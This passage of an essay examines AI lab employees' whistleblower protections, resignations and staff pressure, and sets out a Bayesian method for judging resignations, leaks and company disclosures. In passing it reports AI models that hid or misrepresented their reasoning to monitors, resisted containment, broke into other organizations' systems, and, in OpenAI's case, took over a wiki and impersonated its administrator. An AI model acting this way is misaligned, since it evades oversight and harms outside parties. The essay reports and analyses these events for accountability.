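Journalists and the public are not on the list either. Robinson probably had the kind of job the law covers, but writing for The Atlantic is not a protected disclosure. Coxon trained models and may not have been covered. The law excludes contractors, although an earlier version of the bill included them. Other California law protects any employee who reports a violation of the law to the government, but much of what worries AI researchers is legal. SB 53 is a state employment law, so it probably does little for Google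 DeepMind's staff in London.

The quarterly reports go to the developer's directors. The law does not require the developer to send them to Anthropic's trustees or to the chair of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, though either could ask for them. Sharing the reports would be an easy way to give the trustees and the committee information that managers had not selected.

Employees who share confidential material outside these channels still risk their jobs. Bot Mutiny cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI parted ways with three safety researchers over alleged mishandling of sensitive information. Companies have good reasons to protect secrets, especially those that would help someone steal or misuse a model. But outsiders usually cannot tell whether a dismissal was about security or criticism, and neither can colleagues deciding whether to speak up.

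### Doubts about unreleased models

In November 2026, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) bases this on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates. The sources described models that were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that sometimes hid their reasoning or gave monitors a misleading version of it. Some thought researchers could solve these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also feared that executives would choose profit over safety, and several thought their leaders had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

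Two dozen sources are too few to show how common these views are among thousands of employees, but the companies did not deny that the debate was happening. OpenAI's spokesperson said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and that the company had already delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security.

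One proposal was to keep the most capable models inside the companies. Anthropic's spokesperson rightly objected that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The models that attacked Hugging Face were all in internal testing. Keeping models internal would also make employees more important as a check, because customers and independent researchers could no longer examine the models.

### The argument over leaving or staying

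Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, urged safety-minded staff to leave. Bengio (2026) argues that safety teams are not doing enough to slow a dangerous race, partly because their work can conflict with the company's main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also warns against motivated reasoning. For years he told himself that the risks were remote and that others would solve them, because he wanted to continue work he loved.

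Bengio acknowledges that employees have far more information and resources than the public, and that these are real reasons to stay. He has an interest in their decision because he wants them to join organizations such as LawZero, his nonprofit for building safer AI. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to LawZero, so he can offer an alternative to people who would otherwise move to another frontier developer.

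The usual case for staying is that somebody less careful would take the job. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before Coxon's announcement, describes former colleagues who feel trapped by this argument because they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. The argument makes Hubinger's decision to stay easier to understand, since he thinks the danger is real but that Anthropic is trying to reduce it.

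The replacement argument is strongest for people who can change a decision or see evidence that others would miss. A tester who can stop an unsafe evaluation may do more good inside the company than outside. The argument is much weaker for someone who mainly makes models more capable, because their departure slows the company a little even if it eventually finds a replacement. Many safety researchers fall between these cases, since a method that makes a model more reliable also makes it easier to sell.

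Staying can also become a habit, as it did for the officials Hirschman described. An employee can guard against this by deciding in advance what would justify leaving, such as a launch despite a specific failed test, and telling a colleague what that limit is. Without one, each new compromise may look too small to resign over.

In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) explains that he was joining METR, which independently evaluates AI companies' models. He doubts that governments will restrain AI development while nobody outside the companies can see what happens inside them. METR's investigators still depend on developers for access, as the limits on their Hugging Face investigation showed, but developers cannot fire them.

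### Decisions that staff have changed

Staff pressure has changed a few important decisions. After employees protested in 2018, Google let its Pentagon contract for analyzing drone footage expire and made the weapons pledge that it dropped seven years later. In November 2023, OpenAI's employees helped reverse Altman's dismissal by threatening to leave together. In 2024, Kokotajlo's refusal to sign, press coverage, and anger inside the company led OpenAI to stop threatening former employees' vested shares.

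No public evidence shows that staff pressure has stopped a frontier model's launch or training run. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has attributed its recent training delays to employees' objections. Such objections may still have contributed, since a safety researcher who persuades a manager to wait usually leaves no public record.

Coxon thinks staff influence what executives say more than what they do. In November he said the companies "only give lip service to slowing down" to prevent a mass exodus of staff. He offered no evidence of the executives' motives, and OpenAI did pause in August. But if he is right that executives fear an exodus, employees have more bargaining power than they have used.

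Employees would find it harder to use that power to delay a model than they did to bring Altman back. In 2023, they could protect their shares and support a popular leader with one letter. If they signed a letter demanding a long delay, they would risk their own wealth and oppose the executives they work for. They would also need to agree on what evidence should end the delay, and rival companies might carry on regardless. The possibility that rivals would continue helps explain why more than 1,000 technology employees, including Dario Amodei, asked Washington in July 2026 to support a coordinated slowdown instead. Coxon also considers protest at individual companies less effective than organizing nationally.

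## What outsiders can infer from internal conflict

News of a resignation or leak at a frontier AI developer usually reaches the public without the evidence behind it. Readers learn that somebody was worried enough to leave or leak, but not what the test results were or who had seen them. They can use probability theory to decide how much such news should change their minds.

### How much one piece of evidence should count

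The rule uses odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A claim with a probability of 30% has odds of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. When new evidence arrives:

*posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio*

The prior odds are the odds that a claim is true before considering the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after considering it. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

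In a hypothetical case, an outsider thinks there is a 30% probability that a company's leaders override their own safety policy. A safety researcher then resigns and criticizes the company in public. The outsider thinks the chance of such a resignation this year was 60% if the leaders do override the policy and 30% if they don't, since people also quit in protest at companies that follow their rules. The likelihood ratio is therefore 2, which doubles the odds from 0.43 to 0.86 and raises the probability to about 46%, so the claim is still slightly more likely to be false than true.

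Suppose a document had become public instead, such as an email in which an executive orders the launch of a model that failed a required test. If such a document is ten times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, the odds rise to 4.3 to 1 and the probability to about 81%. Some doubt remains because the model may, for example, have passed a second test the next day.

The result also depends on the starting estimate. Someone who began at 10% would reach only 18% after the resignation and 53% after the document. Two reasonable people can therefore disagree about the company even if they give the evidence the same weight.

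A year without a critical resignation is also evidence. In the example, the probability of such a year is 40% if the claim is true and 70% if it is false, so it would lower the outsider's estimate that the claim is true from 30% to about 20%.

Outsiders can draw these inferences only about a specific claim, which may concern conduct (whether leaders broke a rule), motive (why they broke it) or danger (whether a model could cause serious harm). Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 is good evidence that someone who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic considered the race between them dangerous. But Coxon also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors. Taken with that statement, his resignation is probably evidence against the claim that Anthropic's leaders override their policy, because a critic who had seen them do so would have had strong reason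 to mention it.

### Turnover and linked resignations

A large company will have some critical resignations even if it behaves well. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each safety researcher has a 1% chance per year of leaving with public criticism if the leaders follow the policy, and a 3% chance if they override it. In a team of 20, the chance of at least one such resignation is 18% if the leaders follow the policy and 46% if they override it, a likelihood ratio of 2.5. In a team of 300, the chances are 95% and almost 100%, so a single critical resignation is nearly worthless as evidence. Outsiders would have to look at the number of resignations in the larger team, where three a year would be normal and nine would be alarming. But they seldom know how large a safety team is or how many people normally leave it.

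Several resignations are also weaker evidence if they are connected. If three people resigned independently and each resignation had a likelihood ratio of 2, the combined ratio would be 8, and the outsider's estimate would rise from 30% to 77%. If a single event persuaded all three, the estimate should be much closer to 46%, the figure for one resignation.

Joe Benton had already left Anthropic and planned to write about it later, but he wrote that Coxon's resignation "made me want to say more now". His decision to leave is therefore separate evidence, but the timing of his public statement depended partly on Coxon's. That both men spoke out in the same week doesn't suggest that something had just gone wrong at Anthropic. Benton wrote that his concern was not about one particular company.

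Departures can also share a financial cause, since people tend to leave soon after they can sell their shares. Anthropic's staff will probably be able to sell within six months of its November 2026 listing, so a cluster of departures in mid-2027 would be likely even if its safety work were going well.

### Silence and motive

Until 2024, OpenAI's exit terms put departing employees' vested shares at risk if they refused to sign a promise not to criticize the company. Such terms make a year without public resignations less reassuring. Suppose they silence half of the would-be critics in the first example, so the chance of a public resignation falls to 30% if the claim is true and 15% if it is false. A year without one then lowers the outsider's probability from 30% to only 26%, instead of 20%. A public resignation still has a likelihood ratio of 2.

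Outsiders can infer even less if only companies with something to hide pay for silence. The chance of a public resignation could then be 30% whether the claim is true or false, so outsiders would learn nothing from a resignation or from a year without one.

People who gain from an accusation might make it whether or not it is true, which moves the likelihood ratio towards 1. Musk owned a competing developer when he sued OpenAI. Fortune (2026) pointed out that the trial also carried risks for him, because he was preparing to list SpaceX. His motives influenced which emails his lawyers showed the court, though they don't affect whether an email is authentic.

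A witness can also have interests on both sides. Ilya Sutskever had a competing company and OpenAI shares, and he testified that OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. It is hard to tell which way these interests would bias him overall, so his testimony deserves more weight than that of a witness whose interests all favor one side.

Critics and defenders can also choose which parts of a company's record to discuss. In October 2026, Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, listed nine reasons to doubt Anthropic, including the end of its promise to pause and a letter to Congress, later partly withdrawn, that blamed security incidents on a misconfiguration. Dario Amodei replied by listing choices that had cost the company money, such as delaying its Mythos model, filtering dangerous biology requests very strictly, and refusing the Pentagon's terms. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*,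 agrees that these choices were expensive but thinks other considerations compelled Anthropic to make several of them.

A company of Anthropic's size would produce examples for both lists under almost any leadership, so neither list is strong evidence about motive. A fairer test would be to choose a category in advance, such as every major launch in a year, and count how often the company took the slower or more expensive option.

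Readers cannot examine the motives of anonymous sources or tell whether two people "familiar with the matter" heard the story from the same colleague. The stories can still be accurate, because reporters generally know who their sources are and may have seen documents.

Sutskever's deposition allows a rare check on this kind of reporting. The Wall Street Journal wrote in March 2025 that he had waited for a board that might remove Altman, and that he had expected OpenAI's employees to cheer. Sutskever, who had not spoken to the reporter, confirmed under oath that he had waited but denied that he had expected cheering. The newspaper's error was about his thinking, which other people were less likely to know than his actions.

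### What companies choose to publish

A company that looks for problems and publishes them can appear more dangerous than one that does neither. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is an example. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, states that the company raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" and revealed an eleven-month gap in one of its safety classifiers that it had previously missed. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* covers other uncomfortable admissions, including a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources.

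These admissions are evidence both of problems and of Anthropic's willingness to disclose them. That willingness is less reassuring if the company withheld anything worse. Counting published incidents would be a poor way to compare developers, because the most secretive one would look best.

A developer may leave an incident out of its disclosures because it hasn't found it. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had gained access to other organizations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains how the company found a fourth in August. METR had requested transcripts, and while gathering them, staff noticed a set that the first search had missed. The request thus led to the discovery before METR had read any of the transcripts. Anthropic then scanned about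 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. Outsiders who took July's list as complete would have been wrong, although nobody appears to have hidden anything.

Late disclosure is harder to interpret. In early September 2026, it emerged that OpenAI's agents had taken over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. They had impersonated one of its administrators from late May. Moody (2026) writes that OpenAI seems to have known about this for months without disclosing it. A company might delay disclosure because it is hiding an embarrassment, is still investigating, or considers the episode minor. Internal messages about whether to publish would help distinguish these explanations.

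### Ranking the evidence

The table ranks six kinds of evidence by how much they should usually change an outsider's mind.

| Evidence | Motive | Conduct | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sworn testimony | The witness's own stated reasons | Strong on what the witness did or saw | What the witness feared |
| Securities and company filings | Who stands to gain | Strong on votes, money and contracts | Broad warnings, seldom measurements |
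| Internal documents | Strong if someone wrote down the reasons at the time | Strong on who knew what, and when | Strong if they include test results |
| Named accounts | The speaker's own reasons | Good if the speaker was there | An expert's judgment |
| Anonymous reports | Weak | Useful if several sources are independent | Weak without details that others can check |
| Departures without reasons | Almost none | Almost none | Almost none |

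Testimony ranks first as evidence because lying under oath is a crime and opposing lawyers can ask follow-up questions. Such questions revealed how much of Sutskever's memo was secondhand. Testimony still has gaps, since witnesses forget things and answer only what the lawyers ask.

Filings such as Anthropic's and SpaceX's applications to list shares rank high as evidence because a company that misleads investors can face lawsuits and penalties. A complaint in a lawsuit sets out what one side hopes to prove, so it deserves about as much weight as a named account by an interested party.

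Internal documents would often be the best evidence if outsiders could see all of them. An email from the day of a decision is usually a better record of what people knew than their memory three years later. But the public tends to get a few pages that a litigant or leaker has chosen. That person may release an email showing that a manager knew about a failed test, but not the next email, in which the manager ordered a repair.

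Named accounts vary in value more than any other kind. David Robinson had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, so his description of how the company prepares a launch is much stronger evidence than a former salesperson's would be, but his view on the danger of future models is one informed opinion among many. Even unanimous testimony from insiders would show only that they believe a model is dangerous, and someone would have to test the model to find out whether they are right.

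### The guesses of November 2023

Altman's dismissal is a test of how well outsiders interpret internal conflict, because they had to judge it within days and much better evidence came out later. The board had given them only one sentence of explanation, accusing Altman of not being consistently candid.

One proposed explanation for the dismissal was a technical breakthrough. On November 22, Reuters reported that several OpenAI researchers had written to the board before the dismissal about a discovery they feared could threaten humanity. The discovery was connected with a project called Q* (pronounced "Q star"), which could solve math problems at a grade-school level. Reuters relied on two unnamed sources and had not seen the letter. The sources described it as one factor among several grievances. A source told The Verge that the board had never received such a letter and that research progress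 had played no part in the dismissal.

Q* was a real research project. Reuters later reported that it had become Strawberry, which led to OpenAI's o1 reasoning model in September 2024. But the rumor that it prompted Sam Altman's dismissal was apparently wrong. WilmerHale's review found that the dismissal did not arise from concern about the pace of development, and when the former directors testified under oath, they did not give a breakthrough as their reason.

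The rule explains why the report should not have persuaded many people. OpenAI was always working on something promising, its staff were excited about it, and reporters were looking for a hidden cause. A story like this was therefore fairly likely even if the breakthrough had nothing to do with the dismissal. If someone gave the theory a 5% chance beforehand and thought the story was three times as likely if the theory was true, they should have raised that chance to about 14%.

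Many more people suspected a dispute over safety. OpenAI's mission seemed to conflict with its rapid product launches, Sutskever was leading research into controlling superhuman AI, and two of the independent directors had links to groups worried about AI risk. All of this was true before November 17 and belonged in the prior, so people who treated it as new evidence after the dismissal counted it twice.

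New statements from OpenAI executives suggested that the board had not removed Sam Altman over safety. On Saturday, November 18, Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff in a memo obtained by reporters that the removal resulted from "a breakdown in communication between Sam and the board". He said it was not due to wrongdoing or anything related to the company's finances or safety practices. On Monday, Emmett Shear, the new interim chief executive, wrote that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety.

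Helen Toner later testified that the dismissal had no single cause, which supports both men on the narrow point. Safety was still relevant to the people who voted. Tasha McCauley had worried about the board's ability to oversee it, and Sutskever thought Altman's conduct endangered goals that included safe artificial general intelligence, according to Republic World. Some outsiders correctly guessed that safety was one reason the directors cared about candor, but the guess that the directors feared a particular product was wrong.

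The suddenness of the dismissal also led people to suspect a financial or personal scandal, which neither Lightcap's memo nor WilmerHale's findings support. Others pointed to Altman's outside ventures after Bloomberg reported that he had been seeking billions of dollars for a chip business. Toner gave this guess some support in 2024 when she said Altman had not told the board that he owned OpenAI's startup fund, though her complaint was about disclosure, not chips.

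Outsiders' best guide that week was the literal meaning of the board's own sentence. Lightcap's agreement with it was valuable because the directors had an interest in how they described their decision, while he wanted Altman back and had no reason to help them. He did, however, have a reason to assure customers that there was no scandal. The sentence did not establish whether the accusation was fair, and no court has ruled on that since.

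### What METR learned from withheld evidence

METR has been able to compare some of Anthropic's public statements with the company's private evidence. In October 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developers did not intend) was low as of July. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic had the right to redact or veto the review but did neither, and METR changed only minor points after hearing the company's comments.

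METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

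Someone with only the public report would have reached the same rating for the wrong reason, and the reason affects how long the rating will last, because weak monitoring matters more as models improve. As an invented example, suppose there is a 10% chance that a model attempts something catastrophic, a 1% chance that it is capable enough, and a 20% chance that monitoring misses the attempt. The overall risk is 1 in 5,000. If monitoring would miss 40% of attempts instead, the risk is 1 in 2,500, which is still low. But if a later model has a 50% chance of being capable enough, the same two miss rates give risks of 1 in 100 and 1 in 50.

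The review had its own limit, because Anthropic had written the internal report too. METR got much broader access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR listed the important gaps where it could, and noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

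Here the private material affected the conclusion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the wording of the public and private versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but still thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

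The public wording was defensible as a best guess, but it left out the uncertainty. Readers of the public version would think the company was safely below two, while readers of the private version would think it might already be above. Anthropic's reason for the later redactions is fair, because details of how to speed up AI research could intensify the race. But outsiders cannot tell whether a particular redacted passage was valuable to competitors, embarrassing, or both.

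A bad argument from a company is only weak evidence that its conclusion is false. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on automated research, it found the company's argument inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". On that evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low, but it accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

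All of this relies on METR's judgment, which *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues is not independent. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and that Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. METR's criticisms of Anthropic's reports are some evidence against favoritism, since an evaluator that favored the company would be less likely to publish them. But Anthropic's control over access still gives METR a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

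Cotra (2026), who worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their underlying evidence as they can. Scientists outside the industry could then examine the evidence themselves instead of trusting an evaluator's judgment, and could notice when a company had hired a friendly evaluator. When some evidence can't be published, readers benefit from knowing whether it mattered. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. Readers can therefore rely on that report more than on one with unexplained gaps.

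### A procedure for the next conflict

The next time someone resigns, leaks or sues, a reader can take these steps:

1. Write the claim in one sentence, and decide whether it concerns motive, conduct or danger.
2. Choose a probability for it based on what was known before the news, and leave those facts out of the later steps.
3. Estimate how likely the news would be if the claim were false, allowing for normal turnover and for what the source stands to gain. Then do the same on the assumption that it is true.
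4. Trace each account to its origin, and count accounts with the same origin once.
5. List the evidence that should exist but is not public, and find out who decided to withhold it and why.
6. Calculate the result with a low and a high likelihood ratio. With a prior of 30%, ratios of 1.5 and 4 give 39% and 63%, so the honest answer would be that the claim may well be true but nobody outside can tell yet.
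7. Name the document, test result or testimony that would settle the matter, and return to the question when it appears.
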